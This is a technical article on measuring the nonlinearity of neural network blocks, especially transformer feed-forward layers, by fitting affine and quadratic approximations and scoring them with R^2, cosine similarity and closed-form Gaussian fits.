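# Measuring nonlinearity in neural network blocks by approximating them with low-order functions

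## What does it mean to measure the nonlinearity of a block?

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing vectors (lists of numbers) through a chain of simpler functions. A block is a section of that chain with a definite input vector and output vector. Some steps inside a block are linear, meaning they multiply the vector by a fixed matrix. Others are nonlinear, so equal changes to the input no longer produce equal changes to the output. A network with only linear steps could compute very little, but we have to measure how nonlinear a particular trained block is on the inputs it actually receives. A direct way is to find the simple function that best approximates the block and measure the remaining error.

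People want this number for different reasons. A matrix is easier to interpret than a network block, so Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived polynomial approximations of small image classifiers and inspected the coefficients. They also tracked how good the approximations were during training, to see whether networks learn simple functions before complicated ones. A matrix also takes less computation. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, counts about $8d^2$ multiplications per token for a standard feed-forward block on vectors of length $d$, compared with $d^2$ for a single matrix.

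### The parts of a transformer layer

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Such a model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of $d$ numbers. That vector travels through the model, and every block on the way adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the arrangement in Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, whose design many later models follow. Each layer consists of an attention block and then a feed-forward block, and both act on the stream $h$ in the same way:

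$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad \mathrm{Norm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

The normalization step rescales the vector to a fixed length. The attention block $F$ then mixes in information from earlier tokens, using a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. The feed-forward block treats each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the usual division of labour, in which attention moves information between positions while feed-forward blocks transform features and retrieve facts. After the last layer, one more normalization and a matrix produce scores that the model converts into a probability for every possible next token.

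The classic feed-forward block, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, has the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\varphi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the input to a longer vector, usually of length $4d$. The activation function $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to length $d$. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has $d = 768$ and so 3,072 hidden entries, or units, per block. These blocks hold roughly two-thirds of each layer's parameters, according to *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026).

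The simplest common choice for $\varphi$ is ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother version, GELU, which is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below $z$. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) motivates GELU as the average output of a random gate that keeps $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)$ and otherwise outputs zero. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) describes the common choices as $z$ times the probability that $z$ exceeds a random threshold. A threshold fixed at zero gives ReLU, a normally distributed one gives GELU, and a logistic one gives SiLU, which Llama uses. All of these functions bend around zero and are nearly straight on either side, flat for negative inputs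 and with slope 1 for positive ones.

Llama also arranges the block differently. It uses a gated linear unit, one of several that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed for transformers:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. There are now two projections of the same input, and one scales the other.

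*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that whether the residual stream is linear depends on which variable one changes. The stream is linear in the block outputs because it is their sum, but altering the stream at an early layer also changes every later output, and not in proportion, mostly because of $\varphi$ and the normalization. Any measurement of a block's nonlinearity therefore depends on where the block begins and ends. Balogh records the input to the feed-forward block after normalization, so the score excludes any nonlinearity from the normalization.

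### What remains without the activation function

If one deletes $\varphi$ from the MLP formula, the two matrices merge:

$$W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = Ax + b, \qquad A = W_2 W_1, \quad b = W_2 b_1 + b_2.$$

The long hidden vector then buys nothing, and the block is one matrix and one constant. Everything that makes it more than that comes from $\varphi$, so the question about a trained block becomes how much of $\varphi$'s bend it uses. (This $A$ is generally not the matrix that best imitates the block with $\varphi$ in place. A ReLU unit that is on for half its inputs passes on, very roughly, half the slope, and a good imitation has to allow for that.)

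Removing the SiLU from a gated block leaves a product of two linear projections, which is a quadratic function of the input. Llama 2 7B comes close to this case on some rare tokens, studied by Sun and colleagues, for which a few coordinates of the residual stream become very large. In the feed-forward blocks that produce these large values, SiLU leaves its input for these tokens almost unchanged in direction and length, so output coordinate $k$ is close to $x^\top U_k x$, with a matrix $U_k$ computed from the weights. Although SiLU adds little nonlinearity here, no single matrix would approximate the block well.

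### Approximation and fit residual

The candidates for a simple imitation come in order of complexity. A scalar approximation multiplies the input by one fixed number, $cx$. An affine approximation is $Ax + b$, which most papers loosely call "linear". A quadratic approximation adds weighted products of pairs of input coordinates, so that its output coordinate $k$ is

$$x^\top Q_k x + a_k^\top x + b_k.$$

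Each kind contains the one before it as a special case. At $d = 768$, the affine map has 590,592 free parameters and the full quadratic has about 227 million, some 48 times as many as the GPT-2 block it would approximate. With that many parameters, anyone who fits a quadratic to a language model has to restrict it somehow.

Call the block $g$ and its approximation $\hat g$. Then

$$g(x) = \hat g(x) + \rho(x),$$

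and $\rho$ is the fit residual, which has nothing to do with the residual stream. The usual meaning of "best" is least squares: over a sample of inputs, the best approximation makes the average of $\lVert \rho(x) \rVert^2$ as small as possible. With an affine $\hat g$, the fit residual then averages zero and has no correlation with any input coordinate. It is not noise, though. The block is deterministic, so $\rho(x)$ depends entirely on $x$, only in a way that no affine map can express.

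To compare blocks whose outputs differ in size, one divides by the variance of the output. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over inputs and $\bar g$ for the average output,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - \hat g(x) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - \bar g \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} = 1 - R^2.$$

Belrose and Rigg report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). $R^2$ is 1 when the approximation matches the block exactly and 0 when it does no better than always predicting $\bar g$. The linear $R^2$ of a block is the score of its best affine approximation on inputs not used in the fit, where it can be negative.

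The formula weights each output coordinate by its variance. If one coordinate has a variance of 100 and nine others have a variance of 1 each, an affine map that captures the first perfectly and the others not at all still scores $100/109$, or about 0.92. Transformers do contain such outlier features. Definitions of the score also vary. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a company preprint, divides by the average of $\lVert g(x) \rVert^2$ without subtracting the mean, which gives an approximation credit for reproducing a constant.

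*Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) instead trains a linear map to match the direction of a component's output and reports the average cosine similarity, which ignores errors in length. In *From Alexnet to Transformers*, Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023) object that $R^2$ has no lower bound and uses a constant guess as its reference. They instead find the affine map that brings the distribution of inputs as close as possible to the distribution of outputs, and score the remaining mismatch between the two distributions. This is reasonable for single activation functions, which is what they apply it to, but it would be risky for a whole block because it never compares an output with the prediction for that same input. For example, a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 turns inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 into outputs spread evenly over the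 same range. It would get a perfect score, even though its best straight-line fit is flat and has an $R^2$ of zero.

### Loss and perplexity

All these scores stop at the block's own output. To see what an error does to the whole model, one looks at its predictions. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the cross-entropy loss is the average surprise at each next token, and perplexity is its exponential:

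$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = e^{L}.$$

A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were guessing evenly among 20 tokens. One way to test an approximation is to put it in the block's place, change nothing else, and measure how much the loss or perplexity rises. A rise in perplexity should be reported with its baseline, because the same rise adds more to the loss when the baseline is lower. One extra point adds about 0.015 to the loss when the baseline is 64.25, GPT-2's perplexity in one of Whipp's tests, and about 0.085 when it is 11.32, Salfati's baseline for the larger Mistral 7B.

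### Why the answer depends on the inputs

A ReLU that only receives positive numbers is the identity function, and one that only receives negative numbers is the constant zero. In both cases it is exactly linear on the inputs it receives. When it receives both positive and negative numbers, its nonlinearity is a matter of degree. For a ReLU with standard normal inputs, the best straight line explains 73% of the variance in the output, even though half the inputs fall on each side of the bend. An $R^2$ of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that nearly all the inputs fall on one side. If the mean of the inputs moves two standard deviations to the right, the best line explains 99.5% of the variance.

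Averaging the scores of individual units does not give the block's score, because $W_2$ adds the units' outputs together and their linear parts may cancel. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = |z|$, and when the inputs are symmetric around zero, the best linear fit to $|z|$ is a constant, which explains none of the variance.

Statisticians have long known that how well a line fits a nonlinear function depends on the distribution of the inputs. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) fits a line to $x^2$. If the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best line is flat, at height $1/3$; if they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it is $x - 1/6$. Without the random noise in the textbook's version, the line's $R^2$ is 0 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. According to *Models as Approximations II* (2016), the least-squares slope depends on the distribution of the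 inputs if and only if the underlying function is nonlinear. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) adds that a straight line is more likely to look right over a narrow range, and that it becomes very hard to tell how wide the range is when there are many input variables; a block in a language model has hundreds or thousands.

A linear $R^2$ therefore describes a block on a particular distribution of inputs. How much the distribution matters in practice seems to depend on what changes it. In a preprint covering three small models, the independent researcher Whipp repeated measurements made on Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles. Within each model, the blocks' $R^2$ values on the new texts correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with those on Wikipedia. The average shift was 0.03 to 0.07, though one block moved by about 0.20. The texts differed in subject, but all were English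 prose. Salfati replaced whole layers one after another with linear maps, and the quality of the fit fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over five replacements as each one altered the inputs to the next. The two experiments concern different objects, but they suggest that a block's score changes less when the subject matter changes than when earlier layers are replaced.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

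"Is this block nonlinear?" can mean any of the following:

1. Is its formula nonlinear?
2. Is the map nonlinear on the inputs it receives?
3. Does the nonlinearity matter to the model's output?

Every feed-forward block with an activation function has a nonlinear formula, trained or not, so we learn nothing about a particular network by checking whether its formula is nonlinear. The linear $R^2$ measures how closely a linear function matches the block on the inputs it receives. Replacing the block with an affine function and measuring the rise in perplexity shows how much the approximation affects the model's output. This rise can disagree with $R^2$ in both directions. In llama-160m, a small Llama-style model, Whipp found a block with a linear $R^2$ of 0.96 whose affine replacement raised perplexity by 76 points from a baseline of about 41. In the larger TinyLlama, two blocks had an $R^2$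 below 0.1, yet replacing one of them raised perplexity by between 3 and 5 points from a baseline of about 20. The two measures can disagree because the effect of an approximation error depends on how sensitive later layers are to it.

Balogh's argument shows how easy it is to confuse how nonlinear a block is with how much its nonlinearity affects the model's output. He replaced feed-forward blocks with affine maps, found that in most layers of GPT-2 Medium this raised perplexity by only a few percent, and concluded that most of the computation in these blocks is near-linear. But perplexity measures the effect on the model's output. The rise would also be small if the block contributed little to the predictions, however nonlinear its map, and then a constant vector might have worked almost as well as a fitted matrix. Mean ablation, which replaces the block's output with its average, can separate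 these possibilities. An affine approximation should be credited only with the rise in perplexity it avoids relative to that constant.

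## How is the best low-order approximation fitted to data?

To fit an approximation, one runs text through the trained model with its weights frozen and records the vectors that enter and leave the block for every token. Whipp collected 15,000 to 30,000 such pairs per block from Wikipedia text and set the last fifth aside for testing. A regression then predicts the output $y = g(x)$ from the input $x$, using one data point per token and minimizing the average squared error. The candidate approximations differ in how many coefficients the regression can adjust.

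### From a constant to a full quadratic

The simplest approximation is a constant. The constant with the smallest squared error is the average output $\bar g$, and its $R^2$ is 0 by definition.

A scalar approximation has a single coefficient $\alpha$. Its squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y - \alpha x\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[x\cdot y] + \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

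which is a parabola in $\alpha$ with its lowest point at

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\cdot g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

Signal engineers call this number the Bussgang gain, after Julian Bussgang's 1952 report on distorted signals. Demir and Björnson (2020) point out in *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems* that, for a single signal, it is the only multiplier that leaves an error uncorrelated with the input.

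A scalar suits a block that mostly rescales its input, as a normalization step does, but it can fail completely on a block that changes the input's direction. If a block rotates every vector in a plane by 90 degrees, the output is always perpendicular to the input and $\alpha$ is 0, so the scalar approximation predicts zero for every input even though the block is exactly linear. A scalar approximation also has no constant term, so it can predict the output less accurately than the average output would and get a negative $R^2$.

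The affine map $Ax + b$ can handle the rotation. Setting the derivative of the squared error with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \bar g - A\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the average input. Substituting this and doing the same for $A$ gives $A\,C_{xx} = C_{yx}$, and therefore

$$A = C_{yx}\,C_{xx}^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar g - A\bar x.$$

Here $C_{xx}$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and $C_{yx}$ holds the covariances between outputs and inputs. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) uses this solution to replace attention blocks in large models. The computation is fast, taking about 26 seconds per attention block in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and about 372 seconds in the 405-billion-parameter version.

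Demir and Björnson show that for a function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as GELU, $A$ is diagonal when the inputs are jointly Gaussian but generally not otherwise, so with real activations one has to solve for the whole matrix. The Gaussian case also makes it possible to derive fits from the weights alone.

The formula needs an inverse of $C_{xx}$, which does not exist if the inputs never vary in some direction. GPT-2 comes very close to this by design. Its normalization step subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling them, so the inputs to the feed-forward block lie in a hyperplane, up to rounding error. One remedy is a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the missing directions. Another is ridge regression, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction:

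$$A_\lambda = C_{yx}\,(C_{xx} + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

In a principal direction with input variance $v$, this multiplies the least-squares coefficients by $v/(v+\lambda)$, which barely changes them when the variance is large but shrinks them nearly to zero when there is hardly any. Balogh uses $\lambda = 0.01$ but adds it to sums of squares over 10,000 tokens, which is equivalent to adding one millionth to each variance. A ridge this weak keeps the arithmetic stable but does little to prevent overfitting.

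An affine map of rank $k$, whose matrix can produce outputs in only $k$ independent directions, falls between the constant and the full affine map. Reduced-rank regression finds the best such map by first solving for the full matrix $A$, then projecting the fitted outputs $Ax$ onto the $k$ directions in which they vary most. A rank-$k$ map can be stored as the product of two thin matrices, which takes only $2dk$ coefficients plus the constant.

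Beyond the affine map, the cheapest addition is a low-rank bilinear term:

$$\hat g(x) = Ax + b + M\big((Ux)\odot(Vx)\big).$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ each compute $r$ weighted sums of the input coordinates. The term multiplies these sums in pairs, and $M$ combines the $r$ products into the outputs. Because $M$, $U$ and $V$ multiply one another, no formula gives their best values directly, so they have to be trained by gradient descent. Whipp freezes the affine part at its exact solution, trains only the bilinear part, and stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls. Any improvement over the affine fit therefore comes from the products. Freezing the affine part probably slightly understates what the two parts could achieve together, because the products may correlate with the inputs and the affine part cannot adjust.

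A full quadratic is simpler in principle, because treating every product $x_i x_j$ as an additional input turns the problem into an ordinary affine fit with an exact solution. At $d = 768$, however, there are 295,296 distinct products. The fit needs at least 296,065 tokens to determine its coefficients, and the covariance matrix would take up about 350 gigabytes in single precision.

| Approximation | Form | Coefficients at $d = 768$ |
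|---|---|---|
| Constant | $b$ | 768 |
| Scalar | $\alpha x$ | 1 |
| Affine, rank 16 | $A_{16}x + b$ | 25,344 |
| Affine | $Ax + b$ | 590,592 |
| Affine plus rank-16 bilinear term (Whipp's version) | $Ax + b + M((Ux)\odot(Vx))$ | 628,224 |
| Full quadratic | $x^\top Q_k x + a_k^\top x + b_k$ for each output $k$ | 227,377,920 |

### An example with four points

Suppose the block is a single ReLU and we observe it at $x = -2, -1, 1, 2$, where its outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 2. The average output is 0.75, and the squared deviations from it add up to 2.75.

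For the scalar fit, the products $x\cdot g(x)$ add up to $1 + 4 = 5$ and the squared inputs add up to 10, so $\alpha = 0.5$. The line $0.5x$ misses the four points by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for a total squared error of 2.5. For the affine fit, the average input is zero, so the slope is again 0.5 and the constant is the average output, 0.75. The line $0.5x + 0.75$ misses each point by 0.25, which reduces the squared error to 0.25. For the quadratic fit, ReLU equals $x/2 + |x|/2$, and the parabola $x^2/6 + 1/3$ equals $|x|/2$ at $\pm 1$ and $\pm 2$, so the quadratic $x^2/6 + x/2 + 1/3$ goes through all four points.

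| Fit | Squared error on the four points | $R^2$ on the four points | Value at $x=0$ (true: 0) | Value at $x=3$ (true: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75$ | 2.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $0.5x$ | 2.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.5 |
| $0.5x + 0.75$ | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| $x^2/6 + x/2 + 1/3$ | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 3.33 |

The quadratic matches ReLU exactly at the points used for the fit, but it is off by $1/3$ at $x = 0$ and $x = 3$. The affine fit is off by 0.75 at both, so the quadratic's extra coefficient did capture part of the bend. Measuring how much requires points that were not used in the fit, which is why the linear $R^2$ of a block is computed on held-out tokens.

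The problem is worse with many inputs. At $d = 768$, an affine map can match almost any function exactly on 769 tokens. *Compressed Sensing of Generative Sparse-Latent (GSL) Signals* (Honoré, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2023) measures the nonlinearity of neural networks with 100 inputs by the error of the best linear map, fitted with a ridge term. The paper reports this error on both training and held-out data for a growing number of samples, because a linear map fitted to few samples can appear to reproduce a nonlinear network. By the same measure, a trained network with 16 stages was less nonlinear than untrained ones with 4 and 8 stages, so a function with a longer formula is not necessarily more nonlinear.

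### Gradient training may stop too early

Gradient descent on the same squared error eventually reaches the same matrix as the exact solution, but on transformer activations it can take a very long time. After 3,000 steps of training on GPT-2's second feed-forward block, Whipp's linear map had an $R^2$ of about 0.25, compared with 0.95 for the exact solution.

Gradient descent converges slowly because the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. In each direction, a step reduces the remaining error at a rate proportional to the variance of the inputs there. The steps must be small enough to remain stable in the direction with the largest variance, so each one barely reduces the error in directions with little variance. The number of steps therefore grows with the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. Whipp reports a condition number of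 about $3\times10^7$ for GPT-2's inputs and puts convergence at about 50,000 steps.

This can distort comparisons as well as single scores. Whipp's affine map with a bilinear term, which arranges its training parameters differently, reached the exact affine score after about 3,000 steps. Someone who stopped both fits then would have concluded that products of inputs explain another 0.7 of the variance, when a plain matrix can explain nearly all of it. The figures come from one block in one preprint, but a large condition number slows gradient descent on any model.

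Exact solvers have a milder version of the same difficulty. Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits, too few to reliably invert a covariance matrix with a condition number of $3\times10^7$. Balogh subtracts the averages and applies a singular value decomposition directly to the table of inputs, $X = USV^\top$, with one token per row, which avoids forming the covariance matrix. The table's condition number is the square root of the covariance matrix's, or about 5,500 for Whipp's value.

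### Too few tokens make a block look more nonlinear

A fit on a finite number of tokens finds the best matrix for those tokens, which differs from the best matrix for the whole distribution. For Gaussian inputs, Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the average cost of this difference. If the best linear map leaves an error of $\sigma^2$, a map fitted on $n$ tokens with $d$ inputs has an average error on new data of

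$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right).$$

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof that, for Gaussian inputs, errors in the fitted coefficients cause an expected squared prediction error of $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$ on a new input from the same distribution. With $X$ again as the table of inputs, the coefficient errors have covariance $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$. If the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$, the average of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-d-1)$. The new input also has covariance $\Sigma$, which cancels $\Sigma^{-1}$ in each of the $d$ directions and leaves the factor $d$.

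Balogh fits every model on 10,000 tokens. In Whipp's survey, 15,000 tokens less the held-out fifth leave 12,000. The formula gives these factors for the held-out error:

| Vector length $d$ | Example | 10,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | Smallest GPT-2 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| 2,048 | TinyLlama | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| 2,560 | Pythia-2.8B | 1.34 | 1.27 |

This matters more for blocks with a low true linear $R^2$. At $d = 2{,}560$ and 10,000 tokens, a true $R^2$ of 0.9 would appear as 0.87, but a true $R^2$ of 0.2 would appear as about −0.08, as if the affine map were a worse predictor than the mean output. Because the factor grows with $d$, a comparison across model sizes at a fixed number of tokens is biased against the wider models. Balogh's comparison runs from $d = 768$ to $d = 2{,}560$.

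The correction changes the interpretation of Whipp's TinyLlama results, where the median $R^2$ across output coordinates was −0.02 in one block and −0.21 in the other. Whipp's fits used between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens. For a coordinate with no linear relation to the input, the formula predicts an $R^2$ of −0.21 at 12,000 tokens and −0.09 at 24,000, so the negative values could come largely from a shortage of data. The blocks' overall scores of 0.04 to 0.07 would correspond to true values somewhere between 0.12 and 0.23. The blocks would still be very nonlinear, but less so than they appear from the raw scores.

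The formula gives only an approximate correction because it treats the unexplained part as random noise, whereas a block's fit residual depends on the input. Mourtada shows that the extra error is still approximately $\sigma^2 d/n$ even then, if $n$ is much larger than $d$ and the inputs are regular enough. Gaussian inputs are also nearly the best case. With random noise, the extra error of least squares is at least $\sigma^2 d/(n-d+1)$ for any input distribution, and it is larger when a few unusual data points strongly influence the fit. Transformer activations contain such points. Neighbouring tokens also resemble each other, so 10,000 tokens of running text contain less information than 10,000 independent draws.

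The choice of text can affect the score more than the formula suggests. Whipp's score for the eleventh feed-forward block of GPT-2 was 0.67 with 15,000 tokens and 0.74 with 30,000. More data does not explain this change, since the formula predicts a gain of only about 0.01, and the score for a block in llama-160m fell from 0.47 to 0.40. When Whipp divided the data into five consecutive parts and held out each in turn, the same GPT-2 block averaged 0.43. Most blocks' scores varied less across the five parts, and the standard deviation averaged 0.024. Still, a single score for a strongly nonlinear block should be given a wide margin of error.

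Fixing the token shortage takes little compute, because each additional token requires only one more pass through the model. With about 100 tokens per input coordinate, or roughly 78,000 tokens at $d = 768$ and 259,000 at $d = 2{,}560$, the inflation falls to 1%.

### A few coordinates can set the score

Outlier features can dominate even a perfectly computed $R^2$. To detect this, one can score the output coordinates separately. The per-feature $R^2$ of output coordinate $k$ is

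$$R^2_k = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(g_k(x) - \hat g_k(x))^2}{\mathrm{Var}(g_k(x))},$$

and the ordinary $R^2$ is the average of these values, weighted by each coordinate's share of the total variance. Whipp reports the median across coordinates alongside it. In GPT-2's third feed-forward block the ordinary score is 0.996 and the median is 0.16, so the affine map predicts an outlier feature almost perfectly and most other coordinates badly.

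The effective rank measures how many directions the linear part uses. Whipp defines it as the smallest $k$ for which the best rank-$k$ map reaches 90% of the full affine map's $R^2$. For the same GPT-2 block it is 1. Counting the large singular values of the matrix $A$ is less informative, because they ignore how much the inputs vary and outlier features distort their scale. Because effective rank uses the variance-weighted $R^2$, a value of 1 may mean that the linear part uses only one direction, or that it uses many and one has much larger variance than the rest. The median per-feature $R^2$ helps to tell these cases apart.

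Erdogan and colleagues use a measure that, unlike the per-feature score, does not change when the output space is rotated. They rescale the inputs and outputs so that every direction has the same variance, and pair up input and output directions by their correlations $\rho_i$, called canonical correlations. Their derivation implies that $R^2$ is a weighted average of the $\rho_i^2$, with weights given by the output's variance in different directions. To choose which attention blocks to replace, they drop the weights and rank the blocks by the sum of $1 - \rho_i^2$.

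This sum is a very loose upper limit on the fraction of variance unexplained. If all the correlations in a block with 4,096 outputs were 0.9, the true fraction would be 0.19 and the limit would be about 778. The sum can still be useful for ranking blocks, but it has the opposite bias to $R^2$ because it gives a direction in which the output hardly varies as much weight as the largest outlier.

### Cosine similarity instead of squared error

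The average cosine similarity that *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* reports in place of $R^2$ is its linearity score,

$$\gamma = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(g(x), \hat g(x))\big].$$

The paper tests the score on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The score rises as stronger regularization shrinks the weights, which should make the hidden layer more linear, and equals 1 without an activation function.

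In a transformer the raw score would be too generous. The vectors are anisotropic, meaning that they tend to point in similar directions, so even a poor approximation can have a high cosine with the true output. The paper estimates this tendency from the average cosine $s$ between 1,000 random pairs of vectors, which it calls the cone size, and corrects the score:

$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\gamma - s}{1 - s}.$$

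With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $s = 0.6$, for example, the corrected score is 0.75. Subtracting $s$ resembles the comparison with the average output in $R^2$, but the best constant guess still scores above zero because its average cosine with the outputs is $\sqrt{s}$, which is larger than $s$. If $s = 0.36$, this guess has an average cosine of 0.6 and a corrected score of 0.375, whereas the best constant guess under $R^2$ scores zero.

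The linear map that minimizes squared error can be computed exactly, but the paper trains its linear maps by gradient descent for three passes over the data. A low score could therefore reflect unfinished training as well as nonlinearity.

One advantage of the cosine is that it counts every token equally, while $R^2$ gives the most weight to tokens whose outputs are far from the average. The two measures can rank blocks in opposite orders. In Whipp's longer runs on GPT-2, the best affine map for the second feed-forward block had an $R^2$ of 0.95 and an uncorrected cosine of 0.65, while the best map for the eleventh had an $R^2$ of 0.74 and a cosine of 0.85. The second block is more linear by squared error, but on a typical token the affine map better predicts the direction of the eleventh block's output.

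## What can be worked out from the weights alone?

Every fit described so far requires recording activations on thousands of tokens per block and inverting a badly conditioned covariance matrix. If we assume a form for the input distribution, we can solve the regression analytically instead. Belrose and Rigg do this for Gaussian inputs with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which gives formulas for the coefficients of the best approximation in terms of the block's weights, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. The weights alone are not quite enough, since we must also either estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from data or assume standard normal inputs.

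### The best affine map is the average Jacobian

Write $u = W_1x + b_1$ for the values that enter the activation function $\varphi$. If $x$ is Gaussian, so is every entry of $u$. With $w_i$ as the $i$-th row of $W_1$ and $b_i$ as the $i$-th entry of $b_1$, its mean and variance are

$$m_i = w_i^\top\mu + b_i, \qquad s_i^2 = w_i^\top\Sigma\, w_i.$$

The regression also needs the covariance between the block's outputs and its inputs. Stein's lemma supplies it. For a standard normal variable $z$ and a function $h$ that does not grow too fast,

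$$\mathbb{E}[z\,h(z)] = \mathbb{E}[h'(z)].$$

The proof takes one line. The normal density $p(z)$ satisfies $p'(z) = -z\,p(z)$, so integration by parts turns $\int z\,h(z)\,p(z)\,dz$ into $\int h'(z)\,p(z)\,dz$. In several dimensions the lemma becomes

$$C_{yx} = \mathbb{E}[J(x)]\,\Sigma,$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The least-squares condition was $A\,C_{xx} = C_{yx}$, and here $C_{xx} = \Sigma$. The average Jacobian therefore solves it:

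$$A = \mathbb{E}[J(x)] = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(u)]\big)\,W_1, \qquad b = \bar g - A\mu.$$

This differs from the matrix $W_2W_1$, which one gets by deleting the activation function, only in the diagonal matrix in the middle. For ReLU the derivative is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so its average is the probability that the unit is on, $\Phi(m_i/s_i)$. For Gaussian inputs, this makes the earlier rough estimate exact: a unit that is on for half its inputs keeps half its weight in $A$. GELU has a formula too:

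$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{GELU}'(u_i)] = \Phi(t) + \frac{m_i}{(1+s_i^2)^{3/2}}\,p(t), \qquad t = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{1+s_i^2}}.$$

For activation functions without such a formula, Belrose and Rigg use Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which approximates the integral with a weighted sum of function values at a few chosen points. Computing the constant $b$ also requires the average output, which for a ReLU unit is $m_i\Phi(m_i/s_i) + s_i\,p(m_i/s_i)$.

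The covariance $\Sigma$ has dropped out of $A$ except through the $s_i$. Nobody has to invert anything, so badly conditioned inputs like GPT-2's do no harm. For each hidden unit one needs only two numbers, $m_i$ and $s_i$. (The paper keeps the inverse covariance in its solution and applies Stein's lemma entry by entry, as $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(u_i)x_j] = \mathrm{Cov}(u_i,x_j)\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(u_i)]$. That version holds only if $x_j$ has mean zero. Otherwise one has to add $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(u_i)]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j]$.)

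### Quadratic approximations and a missing plus sign

For the quadratic fit, with the products $x_kx_l$ as extra inputs, Belrose and Rigg need averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(u)\,x_k x_l]$, which are integrals over three correlated variables. Their "master theorem" reduces these to integrals over $u$ alone. The trick is to regress each input coordinate on $u$:

$$x_k = \alpha_k + \beta_k u + \varepsilon_k.$$

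Because all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the errors $\varepsilon_k$ and $\varepsilon_l$ are not merely uncorrelated with $u$ but independent of it. Multiplying out and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi(u)x_kx_l] = \beta_k\beta_l\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(u)u^2] + (\alpha_k\beta_l + \alpha_l\beta_k)\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(u)u] + \big(\alpha_k\alpha_l + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_k,\varepsilon_l)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(u)].$$

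In the February 2025 version, the last term of equation 16 contains the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)$ where it should have the sum $\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)$. For example, if $\varphi$ is the constant 1, and $x_k$ and $x_l$ are the same variable, with mean zero and independent of $u$, then the left side is the variance of that variable. All the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, so the printed formula gives zero, while the version with the plus sign gives the variance. The paper's general derivation, a few lines earlier, also leads to the plus sign, so this looks like a misprint and not a flaw in the method. The sum in the theorem has a similar slip, since it stops at the power $n-1$ although the case $n=2$ contains $u^2$.

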